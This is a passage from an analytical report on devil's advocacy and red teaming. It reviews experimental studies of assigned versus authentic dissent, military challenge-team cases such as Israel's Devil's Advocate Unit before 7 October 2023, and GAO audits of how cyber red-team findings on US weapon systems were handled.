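The expert approach comes closer to that choice. In the late 1980s, researchers disagreed about what studies of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry showed. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989), Charles Schwenk statistically pooled the results of separate studies to try to settle the disagreement, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies.

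Another meta-analysis by Schwenk (1990) compared devil's advocacy with the expert's report. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who did not. The finding concerns individual judgment, so it is relevant to a release decision that one official signs. But a meta-analysis can't correct a weakness that the original studies share, such as an artificial task.

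*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups worked on a case problem using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or an expert's recommendation, either in one room or by computer. Devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using either of the other methods. Groups that worked by computer considered more alternatives than those in one room and were more satisfied with the process, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree.

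The expert in these experiments, like a findings team, gives decision-makers a specialist's report without a debate, and they must decide how far to trust it. But the expert recommends a plan, whereas a findings team demonstrates what is wrong with one. In the patrol ship case, the expert's report corresponds to the planning staff's paper, which the blue team wrote. The findings team's 34 successful deceptions have no counterpart in the experiments. When devil's advocacy beats the expert approach, decision-makers have done better with a recommendation and a critique than with a recommendation alone. Attaching a list of test failures to the same recommendation might have helped them as much as the critique did, or more.

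None of these experiments compared a numerical finding with an argued criticism, so they don't show which has more effect on a choice. A fair test would have to present the same flaw in both forms. Some groups would read an argument that the smaller night watch can't check every label. Others would read that the watch checked 60 out of 100 labels in a trial. A third set of groups would get both, and a fourth would get only the plan.

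Such a test would also need to include some sound plans. If every plan has a serious flaw, the most frightening warning will always look best, and a critic who objects to everything will get a perfect score. Researchers would need to count how many good plans each kind of warning stopped, as well as how many bad ones. Ratings of decision quality, the usual measure in this research, don't distinguish stopping a bad plan from stopping a good one.

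### Assigned and authentic dissent

Nemeth doubted that an assigned critic could be as effective as a real one. In 1998 she and three graduate students at Berkeley began testing this. They seated four people at a table with partitions between them and let them communicate only by computer. The group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". The researchers knew from a pretest that people would pick a low sum, and every participant's choice was below $150,000.

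Each participant received scripted messages in which two of the others agreed with her. In some groups the remaining member agreed as well, and in others he argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this was his real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were identical in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers recorded whether each thought was the participant's own or paraphrased something she had read, and which side it favoured.

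People who faced an authentic dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts in favour of their existing position than the first group did. An organisation that appoints a devil's advocate to make its leaders doubt a plan would want them to have fewer such thoughts.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it helps if listeners know what the devil's advocate really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed dissenting comments from a script. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one known to believe it. Afterwards, participants wrote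 down as many solutions as they could.

Participants who had faced the authentic dissenter produced more solutions and scored higher on a measure of creativity that combined quantity and quality than those who had faced a devil's advocate. The type of devil's advocate made no difference. Even when the advocate believed what she argued and the group knew it, the advantage disappeared because someone had asked her to play the role.

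This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation that listeners ignore a devil's advocate because she would object to any plan. If that were the reason, the sincere advocate should have regained her influence, because the group knew she held the opposing view. Nemeth's explanation is that role-playing lacks the courage of real dissent, and that people engage differently with somebody they can't persuade. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, and the lack of a detectable difference among the three advocates doesn't prove that they were equally ineffective.

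Using scripts was a strength of both experiments, because it meant that only the dissenter's label changed. But it also removed discovery, the most useful thing a red team does. A team that spends two weeks with the planners' papers may find a contradiction that a sincere sceptic at the meeting would miss, though a sincere sceptic given the same two weeks might find even more. Nemeth's experiments can't show who would find more, because every dissenter had the same lines.

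The experiments also did not measure whether a decision changed. The injury experiment counted thoughts, and the management experiment counted solutions after the discussion had ended. More solutions would help a team trying to think of ways a system could fail. But a commander choosing between launching and waiting needs to know which option is better, and she can have many original ideas and still choose badly. Nemeth holds that dissent stimulates thinking even when the dissenter is wrong. That may be true, but delaying twelve ships for three months because of a mistaken objection is still expensive.

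In her *Spirituality & Health* article, Nemeth extends her doubts to red teaming. She describes a form recommended by Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, in which teams compete to defeat one another, as a "pumped-up version" of devil's advocacy, and objects that such role-playing often lacks authenticity. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she speaks more favourably to Schlitz about a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm requires a memo on why the decision is wrong. The writer spends several days on the memo and must then defend it under questioning. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. The practice is also close to what a challenge team does, although her support for it is a judgment based on one firm and not an experimental result.

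Two German experiments used dissenters with no script. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They asked for each person's preferred alternative, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same alternative, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured how much each group favoured information that supported its preferred choice.

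Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which fits the idea that groups look for less evidence against a choice when they feel surer of it. The experiment is more directly relevant to red teaming than Nemeth's because its participants were working adults and had to choose what to read, much as a planning staff must choose which objections to investigate. But it still measured the search for information rather than the quality of the decision, and a balanced search can lead to the wrong choice.

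The other experiment concerned escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even invest more in it. Red teams that report close to a launch date may encounter this tendency. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked people how they would divide money between two alternatives. They formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and assigned a devil's advocate to some of the groups. The groups then made a series of decisions.

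Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Assigned criticism may therefore work best where somebody already has doubts, perhaps because the procedure gives that person a chance to speak. This qualifies Nemeth's conclusion, since the assigned role did some good alongside real dissent. It also raises a problem for organisations that appoint a devil's advocate because everyone agrees. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups behaved rationally, which is a fair question because continuing a project after a loss is sometimes correct.

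The experiments conflict less than they first appear to, because they compared devil's advocacy with different alternatives. It usually did better than consensus or an expert's report in the management studies, but worse than authentic dissent in the experiments by Nemeth and the German researchers. An assigned critic can therefore often be better than none and still be a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees.

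Organisations can find people who already disagree, though they can't order anyone to disagree sincerely. The German researchers found them by asking people for their preferences before any discussion. A chief of staff could ask planners to vote privately on the plan, then put the doubters on the red team. The timing matters because early majorities tend to prevail. Nemeth told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 per cent of the time.

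### Hidden facts and personal conflict

Groups can also choose badly when nobody is biased, because each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists call one such situation a hidden profile. Suppose three officers must choose between suppliers A and B. All three know four advantages of A. Supplier B has six advantages, but each officer knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each officer therefore sees four points for A and two for B, so all three favour A before they meet. They would find that B has more advantages if they pooled what they know, but if they only compare preferences, they will agree on A.

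Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, compared devil's advocacy with free discussion in teams that had this problem, and found that the devil's advocacy teams made better decisions. An advocate can help without knowing the missing facts, because people who have to defend or attack A may mention facts they would otherwise have left out. Waddell and colleagues caution that, in similar experiments, the benefit seems smaller when the better option is more deeply hidden.

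The devil's advocacy teams also had more affective conflict, which is personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues warn that a team using this method may choose the best solution but then have trouble carrying it out. They recommend it only for teams that already have strong habits of constructive criticism, though those teams probably need it least.

Their warning fits the lower acceptance that Schweiger and colleagues found among the middle managers, and the less motivated implementers in the model by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar. None of these experiments followed a group into the implementation of its decision, so the harm to implementation is an inference from how people felt at the end of a session.

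De Dreu and Weingart report that disagreement seems to improve a group's decisions at first, but that the benefit quickly breaks down as conflict becomes more intense. They also cite research in which members whose recommendations differed were more valuable to a team than members whose recommendations closely matched. The practical difficulty is keeping opinions independent without the people who hold them falling out. Written objections may help, since Valacich and Schwenk's groups were happier with the process when they worked by computer, though they also found it harder to agree.

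### Tests with intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts should be a better source of evidence than business students, because devil's advocacy is one of their official tools. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, which are formal procedures meant to protect judgment from bias. A 2004 law requires American analysts to use these techniques, but when Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency, a third said they never used them. Analysts with training used the techniques more, but time pressure made no detectable difference.

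Coulthart also systematically reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. He also concluded that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity, and that weighing the evidence matters more than looking for evidence against one's view. He then ran an experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence. He reports that it confirmed the conclusions about creativity and weighing evidence, but makes no such claim about conflict. An experiment this small could easily have missed a real effect.

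Dhami and co-authors (2019) randomly assigned 50 serving analysts either to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or to work without it. The technique is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Because analysts use it to check their own reasoning rather than having a critic challenge it, the experiment provides little evidence about challenge teams. It does show that researchers can recruit working analysts and randomly assign their methods.

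*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), found that the agencies had done little to evaluate these techniques systematically. It suggested running controlled experiments under conditions like those in which analysts work, and checking whether reports that used the techniques scored better in the agencies' own quality reviews. To test devil's advocacy, an agency could give the same draft assessment to two groups of reviewers, assign a critic to one group, and compare both groups' judgments with what later happened.

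### From the laboratory to a release decision

These experiments differ from real decisions partly in who takes part. Fjermestad observes that the experiments mostly used students, while practising managers took part in the case and field studies. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the field studies support dialectical inquiry. Executives who know their industry may be able to build a serious counter-plan where students can't. Successful cases may also be more likely to be published. The results also vary with what Fjermestad calls active and passive participation, broadly whether people argue themselves or receive arguments prepared by others. An admiral who reads a three-page report is closer to the passive kind, so results from groups that argued among themselves may not apply to her.

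A larger gap is leadership, which Fjermestad finds in the case and field studies but not in the experiments. Laboratory groups usually consist of equals who must agree on an answer with the critic in the room, whereas a commander can ignore a red team's report. The experiments therefore estimate the effect of criticism on decision-makers who have heard it. If criticism would change three decisions in ten among leaders who engage with it, but only one leader in three does so, it will change one decision in ten. A duty to respond is meant to increase the share of leaders who engage, but none of these experiments tested one.

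Because the stakes are higher in real decisions, devil's advocates could be more or less useful there than the experiments suggest. An officer who criticises a general's plan may harm his chances of promotion, while a student who criticises a classmate's plan risks only brief discomfort. Real critics may therefore hold back more than laboratory critics do, so the experiments could overstate the value of assigning one. But a decision-maker who could lose a ship has more reason to listen than a student working on an invented company, so the experiments could also understate it. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, judges that the benefit of devil's advocacy depends heavily on context and notes that it has been studied less in organisations than in laboratories.

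The hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory is the length of time that critics and decision-makers work together. The managers in Schweiger and colleagues' experiment got better with practice, but the experiment could not show what happens when the same critics return year after year to officials who have learned to expect an objection. A standing devil's advocate unit has to keep officials listening for much longer than a laboratory session lasts.

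## Military teams that dispute plans and assessments: case histories

Israel has kept a standing devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence directorate since the 1970s. The United States has used both standing and temporary teams to dispute plans and assessments. The table grades four cases on the six-step scale, where 1 means the release was cancelled and 6 means nothing changed. Two of the teams disputed an assessment of an enemy, so there was no release to cancel, and their grades reflect what happened to the assessment and to the preparations based on it.

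| Team | Mandate | Reporting line | Message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit, September 2023 | Argue the opposite of the main intelligence assessment | Head of military intelligence | Hamas will soon start a confrontation | 6: nothing changed |
| US Central Command's red team, 2012–2013 | Expose flawed logic in war plans | Inside the command, with no duty on planners to pass on its alternatives | Afghan forces may fail, and Assad may survive | 6: nothing changed |
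| Rumsfeld commission, 1998 | Reassess the missile threat to the United States | Congress | The threat could arrive sooner, with less warning | 4: agencies revised their assessment |
| Review of the evidence on bin Laden, 2011 | Test the case that he was in a particular house | The president, through a senior official | He may be there, but the evidence is weaker than its owners think | 6: the raid went ahead |

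Most of the evidence on these cases comes from people who took part or wrote with hindsight.

### A standing critic in Israel

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, although its military intelligence directorate, Aman, had plenty of information about the coming attack. According to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), Aman believed that Egypt would not go to war without enough air power to support a major ground offensive, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Officers discounted information that contradicted this theory, which Israelis call the "conception".

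After the war, Aman set up a control department nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems true". The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, an opinion piece, credits the idea to the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war. But Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, lists four recommendations by the commission, none of them for a devil's advocate. They were to appoint an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, strengthen the foreign ministry's research unit, create a research unit in the Mossad (the foreign intelligence agency), and confine Aman's research to military matters. Roll finds that most of these changes never became established. Rival agencies would have had their own analysts and some of their own sources, whereas a critic inside Aman left its leading role intact.

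Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, writes in *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October* that the department's mandate was to check the quality of the division's research and to present an opposing assessment, mainly on the danger of war. The department's head, traditionally a colonel, reported directly to the head of Aman and did not need the research division's permission to disagree with it.

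In 2008 the unit's head said that its opposing view had rarely been right. He cited Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000 as an exception. Other analysts had predicted a catastrophe on the northern border, while the unit expected the armed group Hezbollah to keep the border quiet, as it mostly did until 2006.

A unit assigned to argue against the main assessment will usually be wrong if that assessment is usually right, but it can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 20 of its warnings of war comes true, that an unprepared Israel would lose 100 units, and that reinforcing a border for two weeks costs 2 units. The expected loss from ignoring a warning is 5 units, so the army should send reinforcements every time, even though most warnings will be false. This works only if the unit chooses when to warn, because constant objections would not help a general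 judge when war is more likely. Without a public count of the unit's notes, outsiders can't tell whether two warnings within a week were unusual.

By 2023 the unit had lost much of its standing. Bar (2024) writes in *7 October* that it had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander than before, and had "lost its relevance". The Cipher Brief reports that it had only a handful of staff. Neither source gives exact staff numbers or the date of the cuts.

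Kuperwasser also says that officers paid less attention to the unit largely because they realised the opposing view it presented was not necessarily its own. They would have had trouble telling its sincere warnings from its routine ones. Nemeth's experiments found a similar weakness in assigned dissent, and in Israel the problem had decades to develop.

### The notes of September 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. According to Stein's *Bringing Politics Back In*, Israel's leaders had until then relied on the beliefs that Hamas was deterred from attacking and that it could not attack on a large scale.

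The head of the Devil's Advocate Unit disputed the first belief. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 television report on a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023. In the letter, he recalled arguing that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel". He thought Hamas had noticed deep changes in its strategic situation, especially Israel's progress towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and signs that the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

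He made this argument in notes dated 21 and 26 September. He repeated it on 26 September at Aman's annual strategic assessment session, and the next day at a weekly debate before the head of Aman. According to the letter, the notes were "widely distributed among all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon".

The Cipher Brief makes a stronger claim, describing the notes as a warning that Hamas would soon launch an attack. A confrontation could have meant a few days of rocket fire, which Israel had been through many times. Kuperwasser writes that it is not known whether the unit disagreed with the research division about Hamas's intentions, let alone about the scale and method of an attack, and that if it did, it influenced nobody.

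The letter is the best evidence of the notes' contents, but it is a summary written eight weeks after a disaster by an officer who had strong reason to show that he had given warning. It supports the claim that he predicted a confrontation soon, though nothing in it indicates that he predicted a ground invasion, a date or the number of attackers.

The reported argument did not address the second belief, about what Hamas was able to do. Stein reports that intelligence officers responsible for the Gaza border expected long-range rocket fire at most and saw "no chance" of a significant ground attack. A general who accepted the notes but shared that view might therefore have prepared for the wrong attack, readying missile defences and leaving the infantry where it was.

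Other parts of the army had evidence against the second belief. In April 2022 Aman's signals unit had obtained a Hamas plan, which the Israelis named Jericho Walls, to attack with rockets, drones, paragliders and motorcycles. On 19 September 2023 the army's Gaza Division distributed a report on Hamas units practising raids and hostage-taking. Soldiers watching the border also reported that Hamas was training for an attack. Senior officers thought the plan unrealistic. Hanauer and Connell recount that one commander threatened an observer with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense".

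None of this material came from a red team, but like a findings team's work, it was specific and could be checked. It did no better than the devil's advocate's argument. The two complemented each other, since one concerned Hamas's intentions and the other its abilities, but none of these accounts describes anyone putting them together for a decision-maker.

If Stein's account is right, the second note also came at a bad time, the day after an apparent false alarm. Stein reports that officers in Southern Command, which covers Gaza, expected a limited raid around Yom Kippur on 24 and 25 September, and that some recommended striking first. The army's leaders refused, but extra infantry battalions went to the border, and the army alerted the air force and mobilised reserve intelligence officers. When no raid came, commanders grew more confident that deterrence was working. The army has denied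 receiving such warnings or considering a strike. The first note can't be credited with the reinforcements, because Stein traces them to Southern Command's own officers.

At about the same time, according to Kuperwasser, the head of Southern Command asked Aman to review its assessment of Hamas. Aman gave the job to the head of the research division's own Palestinian desk, although the control department had been created for this sort of review. The desk head concluded that Hamas did not want an escalation. Israel National News describes a Mossad position paper from about two weeks before the attack, which also assessed that the Hamas leadership in Gaza was not seeking a military confrontation. The handful of people in the Devil's Advocate Unit were therefore contradicting two much larger organisations.

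Israeli writers have blamed the directorate's culture too. Sarit Shapira, a reserve lieutenant colonel, warns in *The Missing Voice* of silencing and aggression towards unusual opinions. In *Between Two Failures*, Uri Bar-Joseph concludes that the mechanisms for control and doubt within the research system failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. Silencing may explain what happened to the border observers, but it doesn't explain the unit's failure. The unit's head spoke twice in two days, once in front of the head of Aman, if his letter is accurate.

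### Doubts at US Central Command

Alexandra Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East and parts of Asia. In *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026), she describes the team's job as exposing flawed logic before it became part of the command's war plans.

The command's 2013 plans for Afghanistan assumed that Afghan forces could protect the government and keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international security mission ended. Its plans for Syria assumed that President Bashar al-Assad's regime would soon collapse. The red team argued that the Afghan forces might not be capable of the task and that Assad might last longer than expected.

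The planners accepted that both things could happen but had trouble including them in formal plans. Gerber gives three reasons: there was no clear process for writing a contingency plan without an explicit order, planners had no incentive to complicate already complex work, and nobody required them to show decision-makers the alternatives. The commander could have ordered a contingency plan, but nothing ensured that he would hear the argument for one.

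Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so the assumption that he would fall soon was wrong. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as American forces were leaving. The team's doubts about the Afghan army proved correct, although the army had held on with American support for more than six years after the international mission ended.

Gerber was on the losing side of the argument and wrote this first-hand account 13 years later. A planner might recall that "might not be capable" came without a date or a probability and was hard to plan around. It is also uncertain how much a contingency plan drafted in 2013 would have helped in 2021. The case is better evidence about how the team's work affected the decision. The team persuaded the planners that its alternatives were possible, but the plans stayed the same.

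### The Army's red team school

The US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies in 2004 to teach planners to recognise bias and challenge assumptions. According to Gerber, it did so because of mistakes in planning for Iraq. American planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces, failed to foresee that purging members of the ruling Baath party could feed an insurgency, and underestimated the rise of sectarian violence.

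The first of those mistakes closely resembles the assumption about Afghan forces that Central Command's planners made nine years later. The command's red team noticed the problem, but the command had no way to use what the team found, and a school could do little to change that.

Within a decade of the school's opening, many of the regional and specialist commands that run American operations had adopted similar methods. Joint doctrine followed in 2016 and later encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review, but it did not require them to, and support was already fading. The school closed in 2021 with no designated successor, leaving red team education scattered across service schools and online courses.

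Many commands kept red cells that imitate an enemy but gave up the standing teams that examined the commands' own reasoning. Mulvaney had feared something close to this in 2012. Gerber attributes the decline to limited time and resources and to resistance to being challenged. She also wants the commands to study which kinds of red team work under which conditions. Without such studies, the school's defenders would have had trouble proving its value to anyone looking for savings.

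### Two reviews credited with an effect

The Rumsfeld commission was much more successful. Congress created it after the intelligence agencies judged in 1995 that no country other than the established nuclear powers could threaten the contiguous United States with a long-range missile within 15 years. In July 1998, its nine members unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could acquire a missile able to do major damage to the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that the United States might get little or no warning.

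On 31 August 1998, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The agencies' next major estimate, in September 1999, gave more weight to what countries could build, as well as to what they would probably build, and treated North Korea as a likely long-range missile threat within 15 years. That revision places the case at step 4. Also in 1999, Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

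How much of this the commission caused is debatable. North Korea's launch came six weeks after the commission's report and would have alarmed Congress without it. The congressional majority already wanted a missile defence before the commission existed. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Garwin, signed the report but remained a critic of the planned system. The commission's authority therefore helped a policy that its members had not jointly endorsed.

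The commission was not clearly right either. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, but the commission's five-year forecast started from a decision to build one. Outsiders can rarely date such a decision, so the forecast is hard to check.

The commission had two advantages that the Israeli unit and the Central Command team lacked. It answered to Congress, which was outside the agencies it criticised and controlled their budgets. It also published an unclassified summary, so the agencies could not quietly ignore its argument. Publication is usually a poor fit for challenge teams, but it worked here because the commission served Congress and did not depend on the agencies' goodwill after it had finished.

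The 2011 review concerned a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living. The CIA had followed a courier there but had no photograph or recording that confirmed bin Laden's presence. Shortly before President Barack Obama decided whether to order a raid, the National Counterterrorism Center, a separate agency, arranged a review by analysts who had not built the case.

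The journalist Peter Bergen, in *Manhunt* (2012), reports that the lowest estimate from this review was 40 per cent. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), write that the estimates officials debated that spring ranged from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Obama later said he found such figures confusing. He ordered the raid, and American forces found and killed bin Laden.

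The reviewers were more sceptical than the CIA's leading analysts, but the president went ahead. If his cut-off was below 40 per cent, like the admiral's in the patrol ship case, any estimate from 40 to 95 per cent would have led to the same choice. Bergen reports that Michael Leiter, the center's director, argued similarly, telling the president that even 40 per cent was far better than anything the government had had in ten years.

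The review is often cited as a success for red teaming, although it apparently changed nothing. It may still have been useful, because if the outsiders had estimated 5 per cent, the president would have had good reason to wait, and he could not have known beforehand that they wouldn't. A scale of visible changes can't measure the value of a review that leaves a sound decision unchanged.

### Whether the procedure was to blame

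Critics complain that red teams identify problems and then nothing changes. Gerber blames the system around the team, saying that dissenting views "die from lack of process". If commanders hear the team's findings only in optional briefings, and planners need not record why they rejected an alternative, people ignore the team's warnings.

Her remedy borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis. By her account, the 2015 revision requires intelligence reports to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why the analysts set those alternatives aside. For war plans, she would require the red team's findings to go to the commander first, and the planners to respond in writing with their reasons for setting the findings aside.

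At Central Command, the first requirement would have closed the gap that Gerber describes. The commander would have heard that Assad might survive and, as the person with the authority to do so, would have decided whether to order a plan for it.

The Israeli case is harder to reconcile with her argument. By his own account, the unit's head presented his challenge, in writing and in person, to the people who mattered. The only thing missing was a written answer, which Aman could easily have supplied. The Palestinian desk had just re-examined and confirmed the assessment, and the Mossad agreed with it. A reply citing both would have satisfied the rule without changing anything at the border.

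A written answer might have done more if it had to address the evidence as well as the argument. An officer who had to justify the view that Hamas was deterred might have looked up the Gaza Division's report of 19 September, or the captured attack plan. This requirement depends on someone having the authority to reject a weak reply, and a military headquarters that used Directive 203 as a model would still have to grant that authority itself.

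Israel also had a procedure for sincere dissenters. Before the 1973 war, Aman ignored the warnings of a junior officer, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov. It later ruled that anyone who disagreed with its assessment must say so in a document called "a different opinion". Over the following decades hardly anyone used the procedure. Nobody issued such a document before 7 October, although several people in the signals unit and on the border were giving warnings through other channels. Kuperwasser believes that such a document would have reached senior levels and required a response.

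American experience supports the same conclusion, since many of the analysts in Coulthart's survey ignored techniques that the law required. Gerber offers no evidence that Directive 203 has changed decisions, and Hanauer and Connell only speculate that similar training would have equipped Israeli analysts to argue against the conventional wisdom.

Stein raises a deeper objection, that technical and organisational changes cannot fix the political causes of surprise. In the summer of 2023 the leaders of two Israeli intelligence agencies warned that enemies saw the country's internal divisions as weakness and might go to war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discounted the warnings, which challenged his political priorities, and signalled that he expected detailed information to support any future warning of war. He had no incentive to question the belief that Hamas was deterred, because that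 belief suited his coalition. A demand for detail also disadvantages a challenge team, which offers only an argument. Bar adds that Aman presented its views to the cabinet only once between September 2022 and the attack, so even its chief had little chance to argue a case there.

The defence that the procedure failed is also difficult to disprove, because any ignored warning can be blamed on a missing rule. It would be more convincing if those making it specified in advance what the rule should achieve. At Central Command, for example, evaluators could count how many alternatives reached the commander and how many contingency plans he then ordered. Counting reversed decisions would be a mistake, because the bin Laden raid rightly went ahead despite real doubts.

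Gerber also proposes relying less on separate teams. She would teach all planners to test assumptions, starting with a module as short as two hours, and reserve permanent red teams for commands with continuous, high-stakes planning, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The Cipher Brief likewise recommends training every analyst rather than relying on "lone designated contrarians". Trained planners would be present from the first draft, but they would be checking their own and their colleagues' assumptions under the same deadline.

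She also proposes auditing a plan's core assumptions at every review and using forecasts to signal when an assumption needs another look. Such a signal could work like a threshold, setting a date for planners to reconsider an argument they had politely acknowledged. For example, Central Command could have written into its 2013 plan that Assad would fall within twelve months. With Assad still in Damascus in 2014, the planners would have had to revisit that assumption.

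## Military teams that attack systems and report findings: audits and test records

American units attacked by cyber red teams must already answer the teams' findings in writing, which is roughly the rule Gerber wants for challenge teams. Auditors have checked several times whether the units do so, and their reports make findings teams better documented than the teams that disputed plans and assessments in Israel and at Central Command. However, these records mostly cover repairs and rarely show whether a red team's findings led anyone to field a weapon later or in smaller numbers.

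### From an attack to a signature

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a typical finding in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). One weapon system gave administrators more powers than ordinary users but did not encrypt its internal communications. An ordinary user could therefore read an administrator's username and password and use them to gain much greater access to the system.

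Under DoD's January 2024 instruction, a red team would report this weakness to the tested organisation as soon as the work ended. Each military department must have one security official who tracks such findings, and a process for deciding which fixes for high-risk weaknesses to fund first.

That decision depends on how severe the weakness is. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2025) describes a scale that the Navy used at its bases. A low-rated weakness has a limited effect, a moderate one a serious effect, a high one a catastrophic effect and a critical one a cataclysmic effect. Assessors would struggle to predict whether an effect would be catastrophic or cataclysmic, and ten of the 14 reports on bases contained nothing rated below high. The assessors may have left out minor problems. Even so, a list on which every weakness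 is rated high or critical gives little help to a commander who has money for only two repairs.

The organisation then enters the weakness in its repair list, which the department calls a plan of action and milestones. Engineers can correct, or remediate, the weakness, in this case by encrypting the traffic. If that would take too long, they can mitigate it, perhaps by keeping ordinary users off the part of the network that carries passwords. A senior official can also accept the risk and leave the system as it is. In a memorandum on cybersecurity, DoD (2020) required programmes to coordinate decisions to withhold or delay a repair with the people who set the system's requirements and the official who authorised its use.

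Accepting a risk can be sensible, for example when encryption might slow down a system that has to react within seconds. It also identifies who made the decision. Auditors keep finding weaknesses that nobody has either repaired or accepted, which means nobody has decided what to do about them.

### Tests of weapons in development

GAO read cybersecurity test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapon systems that were still in development. It also interviewed officials from all the military test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices. It chose the nine offices to cover every service and include weapons with many connections to other systems, so the sample was not representative. GAO left out the names of the programmes and test reports to keep the study unclassified.

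Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could compromise a mission. A two-person team got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Operators often did not notice the attacks. When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing, because the system often crashed anyway. On another system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but people had stopped looking at it because it was always red.

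A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time a team takes to guess a password is a poor measure of security, because an attacker with months to spend will get in whether it takes hours or days. GAO kept the example of a team that guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, but only to illustrate how easy the attack was.

The test reports also recorded what had happened to earlier findings. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in a previous assessment, and the new team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Programme officials told GAO that they knew how to fix the problem, and blamed the contractor for the failure to carry out the fix. In another test, the team exploited ten weaknesses that the programme already knew about. GAO chose both cases as examples, so they show that a programme can leave almost all its known weaknesses uncorrected,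 but not how often programmes usually correct them.

The officials in the first case said they had accepted the findings. They needed only somebody to check that the contractor had done the work, not a more persuasive red team.

Many other officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment, and pointed to the security controls they had installed. Some whose systems had been tested called the test unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the NSA replied that an enemy has no deadline and fewer limits on funding. One test team had only 41 hours with its system, and giving testers a design document can make up for the months an enemy could spend spying.

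The testers have the stronger argument, though not for every finding. An attack that works only with a secret design document deserves less weight than one any visitor could carry out. But several teams looked up default passwords on the internet, which required no help from the programme. If testers recorded what privileged information each attack relied on, officials could discount the attacks that needed it without dismissing the whole report.

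The tests also missed a lot. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, so a programme may have had few findings only because its test was short. The teams looked for the easiest way into a system rather than every way in. They generally used simple or moderately advanced techniques, and did not test industrial control systems or look for counterfeit parts. One weapon ran partly on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers had no permission to attack.

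GAO says that these tests help inform decisions about fielding and that programmes have a chance to fix weaknesses before fielding. It also warns that some of the weaknesses may no longer have been present when a weapon entered service. Because the study doesn't name the programmes, outsiders can't match a test report to a production date. The study therefore offers strong evidence about the state of the weapons but very little about release decisions.

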